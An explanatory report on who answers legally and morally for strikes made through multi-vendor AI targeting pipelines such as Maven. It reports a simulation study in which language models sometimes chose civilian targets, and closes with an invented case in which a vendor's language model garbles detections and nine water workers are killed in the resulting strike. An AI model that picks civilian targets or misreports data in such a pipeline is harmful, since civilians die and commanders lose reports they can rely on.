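# Accountability for targeting decisions when AI systems from several vendors share one pipeline

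## How a shared targeting pipeline works and who supplies it

Military targeting means choosing what to attack, prioritising those targets and matching each to a weapon or other means. Many armed forces now do this through a targeting pipeline, the chain of data, software and people used to find, check, approve, strike and assess a possible target. Government agencies usually maintain the databases, private firms supply detection models and cloud servers, a company called the integrator combines these components into one system, and military staff operate it. If a strike kills the wrong people, the fault may lie in one component or in how two components work together.

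The Maven Smart System is the US military's main AI-enabled platform for intelligence and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, joined shortly afterwards and is now the integrator. The fullest public account of the system is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

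Use of Maven has grown quickly. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran, began on 28 February. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, by CSIS's count, and more than 2,000 in the first 96, according to officials cited in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill 2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gives a figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. It is harder to say how much of that pace is due to the software. Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a history of Project Maven, said the first day's total need not be due to AI (Hendrix 2026, *Project Maven and the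 Age of AI Warfare*), though US Central Command, which ran the campaign, credits AI tools with cutting some work from hours or days to seconds.

The Army's 2024 contract for a Maven prototype was worth $480 million over five years, according to GovCon Wire's *Palantir Books $480M Army Contract for Maven Smart System Prototype* (2024). The ceiling has since risen to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered officials to make Maven a program of record, a formally approved program in the Pentagon's budget, by the end of the fiscal year.

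### The targeting cycle

US forces had a procedure for choosing targets long before Maven, and the software sits inside it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides the procedure into six phases, which staff repeat and often run side by side:

1. The commander of the joint force, a force drawn from more than one service, sets objectives, priorities and criteria for targets.
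2. Staff develop targets. They study an adversary's systems, such as its air defences, pick out the parts that matter and compile a folder of intelligence on each.
3. Staff match weapons or other means to each target's weak points and estimate the harm to civilians and their property.
4. The commander approves, changes or rejects a draft list of targets in order of priority, and staff assign forces to it.
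5. Units plan their missions and carry them out, confirming as they go that the target is still where and what they believed it to be.
6. Staff assess the damage and recommend whether to strike again.

Target nomination is the formal proposal to consider an object or person for attack. In practice, the term covers two steps. Someone first nominates an entity, which opens a folder on it. Once the entity is ready for the list of targets to strike in a given period, someone such as the head of the air or land force nominates it again.

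Target vetting checks whether the intelligence behind a nominated target is accurate. Under the 2018 doctrine, vetting is optional. The commander requests it when staff run a high risk of mistaking what a target is, or when the target may serve civilians as well as the enemy. Intelligence agencies then reply, but their reply does not bind the commander. The stated reason for not vetting every target is that doing so would strain the agencies and draw analysts away from the risky cases.

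Target validation is a check that striking the target would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law of armed conflict (the international rules on the conduct of war) and the rules of engagement (the force's own orders on when it may use its weapons). A board or similar body usually does this check. A target that passes goes onto the joint target list, or onto a restricted list if conditions apply, such as a ban on cluster munitions. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places, such as hospitals and schools.

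A commander or a named delegate holds engagement authority, the power to order or approve a strike. The joint force commander can delegate both validation and approval of the prioritised list. If the expected civilian harm exceeds a set threshold, the decision whether to strike goes to the secretary of defense or the president.

These steps suit deliberate targeting, in which staff know of a target early enough to plan for it. Dynamic targeting handles targets identified too late to include in the plan, usually within the current 24 hours, and follows a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The "target" step includes both validation and the decision to strike. When one aircraft carries both sensors and weapons, its crew may find and fix a target almost immediately and proceed with much less coordination and approval. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication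 3-60, Targeting* warns against equating dynamic targeting with moving targets, because it differs from deliberate targeting in timing. The publication also calls targeting a command function that draws on intelligence staff, operators and lawyers but belongs to none of them.

### Who supplies the components

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through exercises, reports that at least 21 private companies had worked on the system by 2024, though some interviewees put the number as high as 70. The contractor ECS Federal found algorithm suppliers, brought them in and sometimes dropped them. Work ran in 90-day cycles, and the programme sometimes gave several firms the same task to compare their approaches. Suppliers included Amazon Web Services, IBM, Microsoft and Raytheon, as well as small firms such as Clarifai and CrowdAI,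 while the MORSE Corporation ran continuous tests. Palantir began as one of many suppliers and came to share the lead contract with ECS when it became the main vendor of the user interface and workflow software. In 2024, two companies therefore acted as integrators, ECS for the suppliers' algorithms and Palantir for the interface that displays their output.

A 2022 reorganisation split Project Maven between two government bodies. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery, took the computer-vision models, which find and label objects in images or video. The Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the Maven Smart System's licences and managed its text functions. The March 2026 memo then moved oversight of the whole Maven Smart System to that office. Amazon Web Services hosts the platform, according to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank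 RUSI.

Maven's ownership is not entirely clear. A Marine Corps message calls it a government-owned, contractor-operated commercial platform whose data and interfaces belong to the Defense Department. Yet the military services pay for licences to use it, and *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* (Poulson, 2023) describes the software as proprietary and the purchase as non-competitive. The government probably owns the data, the interfaces and its own installation, while Palantir keeps the underlying code. If so, the government would need Palantir's help to explain some faults.

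| Step | Who supplies the component | Who operates it | What passes to the next step | Documented or inferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor feeds and intelligence databases | Armed services, intelligence agencies, commercial satellite firms | Intelligence staff | Images, signals, reports, records of known sites, the no-strike list | Documented |
| Computer-vision detection | National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and contracted AI firms | Analysts, who check the labels | A labelled object with a location | Documented, except which firm's model made a given detection |
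| Fusion on a map | Palantir, on Amazon's servers | Analysts and operations staff | A possible target, shown with the forces and protected sites around it | Documented |
| Language-model queries and summaries | Anthropic, through Palantir's AI platform, at the time of the Iran campaign | Analysts and planners | Answers, summaries, suggested next steps | Tools documented; their part in any particular strike inferred |
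| Ranking of weapons | Probably Palantir | Targeting staff | Ranked pairings of weapon and target | Function documented; supplier inferred |
| Approval | Palantir supplies the workflow; the power to approve comes from the chain of command | Commander or delegate, with a lawyer's advice | An order to strike | Procedure documented; the care taken in practice mostly unknown |
| Strike | Makers of aircraft, missiles and data links | Firing unit or aircrew | A report of the engagement | Documented in outline |
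| Assessment | The same sensors; Maven stores the results | Intelligence analysts | A damage report and perhaps a proposal to strike again | Documented; degree of automation uncertain |

### One target's path through Maven

Suppose a satellite photographs a missile launcher parked beside a warehouse. The image enters the targeting pipeline along with data from many other sources. Central Command's installation of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has risen considerably since. The data includes images, radar, intercepted signals and documents, and *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* also lists phone locations and social media posts. Officials say the text alone comes to about 6 million pages a day.

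The pipeline uses databases that people compiled earlier alongside the live feeds. Forecast International's *AI in Iran*, drawing on the journalist Shashank Joshi, describes an intelligence directorate that builds a database of thousands of possible targets together with the no-strike lists. Even if the launcher is new to the analysts, the warehouse probably already has an entry, perhaps one that is years old. An error in an outdated entry can persist through every later step, as investigators believe happened before the strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran.

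A computer-vision model finds the launcher in the new image and labels it, and a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen. Friendly forces and no-strike sites appear in blue. An analyst reviews the label and can reject it. Accuracy varies with conditions. The soldiers Probasco interviewed noticed one algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators sometimes switched algorithms off when accuracy fell. If the model misses a launcher, no box appears, so the analyst's review is unlikely to catch the error.

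Palantir's software then places the detection on a map alongside the system's other data on that location. Stanley has said that this work once took eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, recalled that staff spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Fusion removes that labour, but also some of the occasions when a person handling the data might have noticed something odd.

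At this point the analyst may use a large language model, a general model that reads and writes text. In Maven this was Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon has since moved to replace after a contract dispute. Unpublished Palantir documents reviewed by CSIS list tools for querying uploaded files, setting up interactive assistants and building functions that run on a language model. Palantir has also published two relevant examples. In one, detections from another company's AI entered Maven and became available to such assistants. In the other, an assistant used drone detections to recommend next steps. An analyst could presumably ask which launchers have appeared near the warehouse this month and get a written answer. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the geospatial agency, told Manson that language models can process thousands of detections and find patterns over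 time.

Claude's role in the Iran campaign is much less certain. Manson reports that both computer vision and Claude were used there, but published accounts conflict on what Claude did. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders could use Maven with Claude to generate lists of targets by type, rank them by strategic importance and get new lists after the system had processed damage reports. Forecast International says that Claude coordinates other modules rather than directly recommending targets, and that Maven could run without it if staff did more steps by hand. Neither account is conclusive, because Klare names no source for the passage and Forecast International acknowledges that its description of Maven's structure is somewhat speculative. Palantir's published example of an assistant recommending next steps suggests that the language model can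 make some recommendations, but it does not show how officers used the software in March 2026. Any claim that a language model put a particular Iranian site on a target list is therefore still an inference.

The evidence on how weapons are ranked is firmer. Once a user selects the launcher, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other units that could strike it. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. CSIS does not say who wrote the algorithm. The doctrine places this matching in phase three, when staff must also estimate civilian harm, and the military has its own models of munitions effects for that purpose. According to RUSI, Maven hosts tools, many of them AI-enabled, for tasks that include estimating collateral damage. An officer who saw only time, distance and fuel would have much less information than the doctrine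 requires.

The request then goes through Maven up the chain of command to someone with engagement authority. A military lawyer advises the commander, who decides. Stanley says the user goes from identifying a target to acting on it within one system, and Klare reports him saying that a commander can do this by clicking on a screen. According to Forecast International, people select all the targets, in line with Pentagon policy. RUSI considers it still unclear how closely they examined the AI components' output in Iran.

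The order can reach the weapon with very little further handling. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, a Palantir representative told Rozouvan about a message sent over Link 16, a military data link, to an aircraft's fire-control computer, so that the pilot only had to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. Palantir's head of UK defence work told Rozouvan that the military customer decides how far to automate, within legal bounds. Someone on the customer's side therefore makes that choice, perhaps months before any strike, and it affects which errors every later operator has a chance to catch.

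After the strike, sensors observe the site again, analysts judge the damage, and Maven stores their assessment. If the launcher survived, staff may recommend another attack, and the cycle begins again, using a record the pipeline produced.

### Why "AI targeting system" misleads

Forecast International disputes some press reports' description of Maven as an AI targeting system, saying that only some of its modules are AI and that its software for fusing data and assessing damage is older than large language models. Probasco calls Maven a decision-support system, meaning software that informs or recommends decisions that a person then makes. Much of its use is unrelated to choosing targets. The Marines file their situation reports through it, and ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) lists logistics, force readiness and budgeting data among its newer uses.

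The phrase also suggests one machine with one maker, which is a larger problem for anyone trying to establish who answers for a strike. In the launcher example, the mistake could be an intelligence agency's old entry for the warehouse, a model supplier's wrong image label that an analyst passed, a targeting cell's poor estimate of the blast, or a commander's hurried approval. Calling any of these "Palantir's error" would not describe it well.

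Calling the software "decision support" correctly places the formal power to decide with a person, but leaves unclear how much deciding that person does. According to Rozouvan's evidence, the same software can run with a single human confirmation between sensor and weapon.

### NATO's version

RUSI names China, Russia, Ukraine and Britain among the countries that have brought AI into targeting work. NATO's pipeline is a useful comparison because an alliance runs it and suppliers from several countries feed it. In March 2025, NATO's communications agency signed a contract with Palantir for Maven Smart System NATO, a version of Maven for Allied Command Operations, one of the alliance's strategic commands. DefenseScoop reported that NATO listed targeting among the system's purposes. Rozouvan reports in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* that the purchase took six months,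 without competing bids, and that Maven was by then already in use in nine member states.

As in the American system, Palantir develops and delivers the platform, and other firms connect their products to it. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) explains that users can add analytical tools from other vendors while everyone works from the same underlying data. In November 2025 NATO held an industry day to find such tools. ThreatCluster's *NATO Integrates AI-Powered Solutions to Enhance Military Intelligence* (2026) says that more than 80 vendors applied and four were chosen, but it is a weak source because it is a machine-written digest of Palantir's posts. The three vendors it names are Quantum Systems of Germany, Hadean of Britain and Safran.AI of France, whose algorithms analyse satellite images. It also says that Amazon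 hosts the system in Stockholm. AFCEA, an association for military communications, reported that a further ten prototypes, picked from 425 applications to NATO's innovation accelerator, were to follow.

Both pipelines have a single integrator, a commercial cloud host and replaceable detection models. Because both run on Palantir's software, their similarity is weak evidence of how another company might build one. Their legal and doctrinal settings differ. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, defines a target as any area, structure, object, person or group against which forces can use a lethal or non-lethal capability. The United States entered a reservation stating that it defines the term more narrowly and may follow its own doctrine in coalition operations. Officers from two allied states could therefore apply different tests to the same object on the same map.

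### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

In a pipeline with many suppliers, accountability, moral responsibility and liability can fall on different people, though the words are often used interchangeably. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and face consequences for it. If the warehouse beside the launcher turns out to be a clinic, the commander who approved the strike must account for it, even if an agency's database was wrong. The 2018 doctrine states that vetting replies from intelligence agencies are "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike". RUSI extends the duty to analysts and technicians and argues that automation does not remove it. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, which depends on what a person did, knew and could reasonably have found out. An analyst who recognised the clinic and kept quiet may deserve more blame than the commander,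 and so may an engineer who knew that the detection model failed on such buildings. Liability is a legal obligation to pay compensation or suffer a penalty, and it depends on statutes, treaties and contract terms. A court could find nobody liable for the strike even though the commander had to account for it and the analyst deserved blame.

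## What states, commanders and staff are legally responsible for

One strike on a clinic can lead to several legal claims. Another state can hold the attacking state responsible, a prosecutor can charge an individual with a war crime, and a court-martial can try an officer for neglecting a duty. Each claim requires different proof, especially of what people knew, so a strike can break the law without anyone having committed a crime.

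### The state's responsibility for its forces

The basic rules on state responsibility come from the International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of lawyers that codifies international law. Courts and governments widely cite its articles as existing law, although the articles are not a treaty. A state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. Article 4 attributes to a state the conduct of its organs, meaning any person or body with that status under the state's own law. Soldiers, staff officers and intelligence agencies qualify. Under Article 7, the state remains responsible when these people or bodies exceed their authority or disobey instructions. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, has a similar rule for armed forces in Article 91.

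For these purposes the state is a single legal person, so an injured state need not work out whether the error began in an intelligence agency's database or in a targeting cell. It also does not usually have to show that anyone meant harm. According to the International Law Commission's commentary (2007), intention is irrelevant unless the obligation itself includes a mental element. Omissions count as well as actions, so a failure to correct an old entry for the clinic could be part of the breach.

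When soldiers order and fire a strike, a claimant rarely needs to show that a contractor's conduct is also attributable to the state. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) makes a similar argument about military cyber commands, saying that if the command fields an autonomous system, attribution does not depend on who or what carried out the action. The same reasoning should apply to a missile unit acting on a supplier's output. Attributing the supplier's own conduct to the state is harder. A company that supplies a detection model is not normally an organ of the state, so its conduct is attributable only on narrower grounds, such as Article 8, which covers people acting on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice read "control" strictly in 1986, when it declined to attribute to the United States everything done by the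 contras, the Nicaraguan rebels it supported.

The breach is usually harder to prove. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilian objects, but lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake breaks that rule. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, describes the obligation as objective, meaning that the target must actually be a military objective. The United States considers a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target was lawful to be enough. The state would be responsible for attacking the clinic under the objective reading, even if its staff had checked everything they could. Under the American reading, a claimant would have to show that the belief was unreasonable, and the argument would then be about how staff verified the target.

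### When another state helps

Allies supply images, intelligence, bases and sometimes whole components. Under Article 16, a state that aids another state's wrongful act is responsible if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be wrongful if it committed the act itself. In its commentary, the International Law Commission also requires that the assisting state intend to facilitate the wrongful conduct, a condition that isn't in the article's text. The aid must have contributed significantly to the act but need not have been essential.

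This makes Article 16 difficult to apply to a shared pipeline. A country that feeds satellite images into an ally's system often does not know which strikes will follow, and in the commission's view a state giving aid does not normally take on the risk that the recipient will misuse it. The case against the country would be stronger if it kept sending images after learning that its ally was repeatedly using them to hit clinics. A claimant would then need to prove only knowledge under the article's wording, but would also need to prove intention if the commentary were accepted.

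After American aircraft flew from British bases to bomb Tripoli in 1986, Libya held Britain partly responsible. Britain replied that the raid was lawful self-defence, which would mean there was no wrongful act to assist. Even when Article 16 applies, the assisting state is generally responsible only for its own contribution to the strike.

If two allies jointly carry out an unlawful strike, the injured state can hold each of them responsible for all of it. Article 47 bars that state from recovering more than its loss and lets the allies seek contributions from each other. Nauru relied on the same principle of responsibility when it sued Australia alone over a territory that Australia had administered with Britain and New Zealand. The International Court of Justice let the case proceed. Australia then agreed to pay the full amount of the claim in instalments, and the other two governments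 later contributed.

An ally that knows of an error and says nothing could also be responsible. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for damage to British ships from mines that Yugoslavia had apparently laid, because Albania must have known of the mines and gave no warning. Yugoslavia's role did not reduce Albania's responsibility. It is much less clear whether a state must warn a partner about a wrong entry in a shared target database, since Albania's duty concerned its own waters.

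A claimant may struggle to find a court that will hear a case against a state for assisting another state's strike. The International Court of Justice will not rule on one state's responsibility if it would first have to judge the conduct of another state that has not consented to its jurisdiction. A case against a NATO member for assisting an American strike could fail for that reason. The International Law Commission points out that the assisting state is still responsible and that governments can still protest through diplomatic channels.

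### The duties of those who plan or decide

The legal duties of people inside the pipeline come mainly from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. The article addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who must take every practicable step to confirm that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or minimise civilian harm, and must not launch an attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, and warn civilians where circumstances permit.

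Article 57 does not list ranks or job titles. A commander with engagement authority clearly decides on attacks, and targeting staff clearly plan them, but analysts are a less obvious case. In *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, Quéguiner (2006), then a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), places responsibility at every link of the chain. Intelligence services answer for unreliable information, he writes, while commanders answer for wrong decisions made on reliable information through incompetence, negligence or bad faith. A speaker at a round table held by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021) tied the duty to the authority and practical ability to take precautions, and noted that some states had limited the duty through declarations or reservations. By the speaker's test, an engineer who trained a detection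 model has no Article 57 duty for a particular strike, because the engineer cannot stop it, but an analyst who can reject the model's label may well have one.

The first paragraph of Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians in all "military operations", a broader term than "attacks". Quéguiner argues that this paragraph has legal force of its own and covers troop movements and deployments before combat. A lawyer could try to extend it to work done long before any strike, such as maintaining a target database or deciding how far to automate the path from sensor to weapon. Quéguiner does not go that far, and the extension is untested.

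Feasible precautions are those that are practicable in the circumstances. According to Quéguiner, no state has to own advanced reconnaissance equipment, but attackers must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to them. This probably makes the duty stricter for a force with Maven than for one without it. If an analyst already has a recent satellite image of the warehouse on screen, checking it is hardly impracticable. Staff must seek more information when in doubt and check again if time has passed between planning and attack.

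Speed can limit the precautions that staff are able to take. At the rate Stanley gave for the Iran campaign, US forces struck a target about every four minutes on average, though many teams worked at once. Quéguiner accepts that staff may use quicker procedures for targets that appear suddenly, provided they still allow real precautions. He also cites Human Rights Watch's findings from Iraq in 2003, where estimates of civilian harm worked fairly well for planned targets but badly for sudden ones. A commander who chooses a fast tempo against fixed buildings has a weaker excuse for taking fewer precautions than one facing a launcher about to fire, because a strike on a building can wait for more checks.

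A confidence score also cannot settle whether staff have verified a target sufficiently. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject a single threshold of certainty for attackers, arguing that it neither matches practice nor properly balances the interests at stake. A label marked 90 percent certain might therefore be enough for a tank in open desert but far too little for a truck beside a clinic. Whether verification was sufficient also depends on facts that outsiders rarely have, which is one reason to accept Trumbull's view in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026) that this body of law cannot give the public the clarity it wants immediately after an attack kills civilians.

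### States outside the treaty

The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I, so Article 57 binds it only to the extent that the rule is also customary law, meaning a general practice that states accept as law. The ICRC's study of customary law includes precautions in attack as Rule 15, as Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation, explains. Just Security also treats the duty to verify targets as custom that binds the United States. However, the US government has criticised the study's methods, and *The Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities in Additional Protocol I*, a review of American policies and legal documents, found no single authoritative list of the protocol's rules that the United States accepts.

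The disagreement over the duty to verify has narrowed. In 2023 the Department of Defense added a section to its Law of War Manual on feasible precautions to verify military objectives. It also accepted a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the West Point military academy, calls this a reversal of the department's longstanding position and examines whether customary international law requires such a presumption. The department's general counsel added that commanders may still act quickly on good-faith assessments, and that the manual does not necessarily represent the whole government's view. American targeting staff thus have a duty to verify under their own department's reading of the law, whatever the status of Article 57.

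More recent doctrine raises the question of who decides on an attack when software starts the process. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April to envisage systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Lawyers disagree over whether Article 57 requires human judgment or only an analysis that a machine might someday perform as well. Even if software did the analysis, the commander who put the system into operation would find it hard to deny any part in deciding on its attacks.

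### War crimes and command responsibility

Under Article 25 of the *Rome Statute*, the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, individuals can face punishment for war crimes that they commit, order or assist. The article's fourth paragraph preserves the separate responsibility of states. Relevant crimes include intentionally directing an attack against civilians or civilian objects, and launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm.

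Unless the statute provides otherwise, Article 30 requires the accused to have acted with intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. An officer who sincerely believes that the clinic is a missile store therefore lacks the intent to attack a civilian object, even if the officer formed that belief carelessly.

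Command responsibility, under Article 28 of the *Rome Statute*, has a lower mental requirement. It applies to military commanders whose forces commit crimes while under their effective control. The prosecution must show that the commander knew or "should have known" about the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them, or to refer them for investigation. Just Security gives a stricter test, that the commander knew or consciously disregarded clear information, but the treaty uses that wording for civilian superiors.

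Even the lower standard may not help much after a targeting error, because Article 28 requires a crime by the commander's forces. If the analyst and the planner both made honest mistakes, there was no crime for the commander to prevent. The model cannot have committed one either, because it cannot form criminal intent. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* calls this problem a *mens rea* gap, after the legal term for a guilty mind. The paper also notes that a commander who authorises an autonomous system in advance can later claim ignorance of what it did.

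The United States has not joined the Rome Statute. Its own war crimes law covers murder, mutilation and intentionally causing great bodily harm, but excludes collateral damage and lawful attacks, so an honest targeting error would be difficult to prosecute there.

### Whether recklessness is enough

An officer who realises that a building may well be a clinic and approves the strike anyway is reckless, meaning that they take a serious and unjustified risk. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness can make the attack a war crime.

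Those who argue that recklessness is not enough rely on Article 30 of the Rome Statute, which requires awareness that a consequence will occur, not just that it might. Just Security takes this view and adds that even gross negligence would not suffice. At the International Criminal Court, a preliminary ruling in the Lubanga case accepted a form of recklessness in 2007, but another chamber rejected it in the Bemba case in 2009, and later judgments have required near certainty.

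Recklessness is probably not enough for a conviction at the International Criminal Court, but it may be enough in a court that applies the older standard in Additional Protocol I. Under the Protocol, wilfully making civilians the object of an attack that kills or seriously injures them is a grave breach, and in the ICRC's commentary, "wilfully" includes recklessness but not ordinary negligence. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took the same view in 2003 when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who had commanded forces besieging Sarajevo. Quéguiner also cites the legal scholar Stefan Oeter, who argued in 1995 that an attack on mere suspicion could be a war crime because lack of information does not excuse it.

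The dispute matters in practice when a pipeline's error rate is known. Suppose tests show that 1% of the targets it nominates are wrong. If nobody catches the errors, a commander who strikes 13,000 targets can be practically sure that about 130 are wrong, yet has good reason to think any single target is lawful. The crime concerns a particular attack, so knowing the error rate probably does not amount to the intent that Article 30 requires. Under a recklessness standard, a prosecutor could ask whether the commander was justified in taking that risk when a further check might have taken ten minutes.

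### Dereliction of duty

Dereliction of duty is an easier charge to prove under American military law, because the prosecution does not have to show that anyone meant to hit a civilian building. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the US military's criminal code, punishes anyone subject to the code who is "derelict in the performance of his duties". According to the Department of Defense (2015), the prosecution must prove that the accused had certain duties, knew or reasonably should have known of them, and failed to perform them, either wilfully or through neglect or culpable inefficiency.

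The leading case on negligence is the U.S. Court of Military Appeals' *United States v. Lawson* (1993). Lawson, an officer, argued that a court should not convict him for exercising professional judgment unless he had been grossly negligent. He also contended that simple negligence suited only basic duties, not more sophisticated tactical decisions. The court rejected the argument and held that simple negligence was the proper standard. His sentence included dismissal from the service and 49 days' confinement. A targeting officer could therefore expect little help from arguing that checking a target calls for judgment.

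Under the 2024 edition of the military's trial manual, dereliction of duty is also a more serious offence when it causes death or grievous bodily harm, according to *Article 92 UCMJ Dereliction of Duty*, a guide by the law firm UCMJ Defense.

Just Security considers Article 92 the most realistic route to individual punishment after an error like the one at Minab, but the prosecution must tie a specific duty to a specific person. If every office assumes that another office checks the age of database entries, there may be nobody to charge. The code covers uniformed service members and, although Just Security says otherwise, some civilians serving with forces in the field during a war or contingency operation. It would not normally cover a company's engineers at home. The people most exposed to prosecution are thus those in uniform with clearly written tasks, who may be quite junior.

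### Does dividing the work leave nobody responsible?

Dennis Thompson, an American political theorist, described the "problem of many hands" in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, he wrote, that it is difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible for the result. He still wanted to judge officials individually, by what each contributed and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

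Machines may make the problem worse. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for harm done by learning machines whose behaviour neither their makers nor their operators can predict. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) applies the idea to a process that runs from design and training data through testing to use, in which the harm is clear but no single stage rightly bears the blame. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in 2007. He found it unsatisfactory to blame the programmer, who cannot foresee what a sufficiently autonomous weapon will do, the commander, who does not control its choices, or the machine, which nobody can meaningfully punish. Sparrow thought that a war can be fought justly only if someone can justly answer for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

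Sparrow's argument applies only loosely to a decision-support system, because a person still chooses each target. It would apply more closely to the systems the Pentagon's new doctrine envisions.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, worried instead that people will blame the wrong person. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator in a "moral crumple zone" takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's examples was the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the criticism fell on pilots who had struggled to understand what their automated aircraft was doing. An analyst who approves hundreds of correct labels a day and then one wrong one could be blamed in the same way.

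One good reply to the claim that nobody is responsible is that commanders accept responsibility when they choose to use a system. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) compares the operator of a military AI to the handler of a combat dog, who is responsible for the dog's mistakes because deciding when to remove its muzzle is part of the job. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) similarly argues that armed forces assign responsibility through command and do not require direct control over every action; for example, a general is responsible for a battalion without directing each soldier's fire.

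*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports on 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 chose military actions. All three sometimes chose civilian targets, but LLaMA did so 3.47 times per simulation on average and Gemini 0.90 times. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model amounts to choosing a level of legal and moral risk. These are older models without military adaptation, so the results are little evidence of how systems now in use behave. Still, an official who can measure such differences before choosing a model cannot easily call its errors unforeseeable.

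The comparison with a dog handler works less well for a pipeline with many suppliers. A handler trains with one dog and learns its habits, while a commander using Maven relies on models from several firms. Those models may change between operations, and somebody else probably chose them. The officials who selected and approved the components must therefore share responsibility for accepting the system's risks, and they need to have told the commander what those risks were.

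Another view is that the state remains responsible, however many people and machines took part. Rebecca Crootof, an American legal scholar, has proposed "war torts", under which states would be liable for serious harm caused by autonomous weapons even if no individual had committed a crime. This would help victims more than a search for one guilty person, if a court or other body would hear their claims. But state responsibility alone gives individual officers little reason to be careful, because the state would pay any compensation.

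The claim that nobody is responsible is therefore legally wrong, although a court often could not convict anyone of a war crime. A more serious problem may arise before the strike, when no person is sufficiently aware, able or motivated to prevent the harm. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* describes this as an "active responsibility gap". *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) warns that people under time pressure may defer to recommendations that seem objective, and that systems made of several agents and tools make it unclear who was supposed to be supervising. Prosecuting people afterwards does little about this. Naming the responsible people in advance could do more. Australia does this by requiring its accountable officers to document each delegation, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

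### A wrong summary of a correct detection

The following case is invented. Firm A's computer-vision model correctly labels a missile transporter in a quarry and six water tankers at a city depot four kilometres away. Firm B's language model mixes up the two records when summarising the day's detections and places the transporter at the depot. A captain on the planning staff reads the summary and nominates the depot as a target without opening the images. A colonel with engagement authority approves the strike, which kills nine water workers.

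| Layer of law | Whose conduct is at issue | What a court or investigator would ask | Likely answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State responsibility | The attacking state | Did its forces attack a civilian object or fail to take feasible precautions? | Probably responsible; the captain and colonel are its organs, whichever firm made the error |
| Assistance by another state | An ally whose satellite took the images | Did it know the circumstances and intend to help an unlawful strike? | Not responsible |
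| Article 57 | The captain and colonel, perhaps an analyst | Could they have checked the images in the time available? | Probably a breach if the images were easy to open and the target could wait |
| War crime | The captain and colonel | Did either mean to attack a civilian object? | No |
| Command responsibility | The colonel | Did subordinates commit a crime that the colonel knew or should have known about? | No, because there was no underlying crime |
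| Article 92 | The captain, the colonel, the officer who approved the summary tool | Did this person have a duty to check, and neglect it? | Possibly, depending on orders and training |

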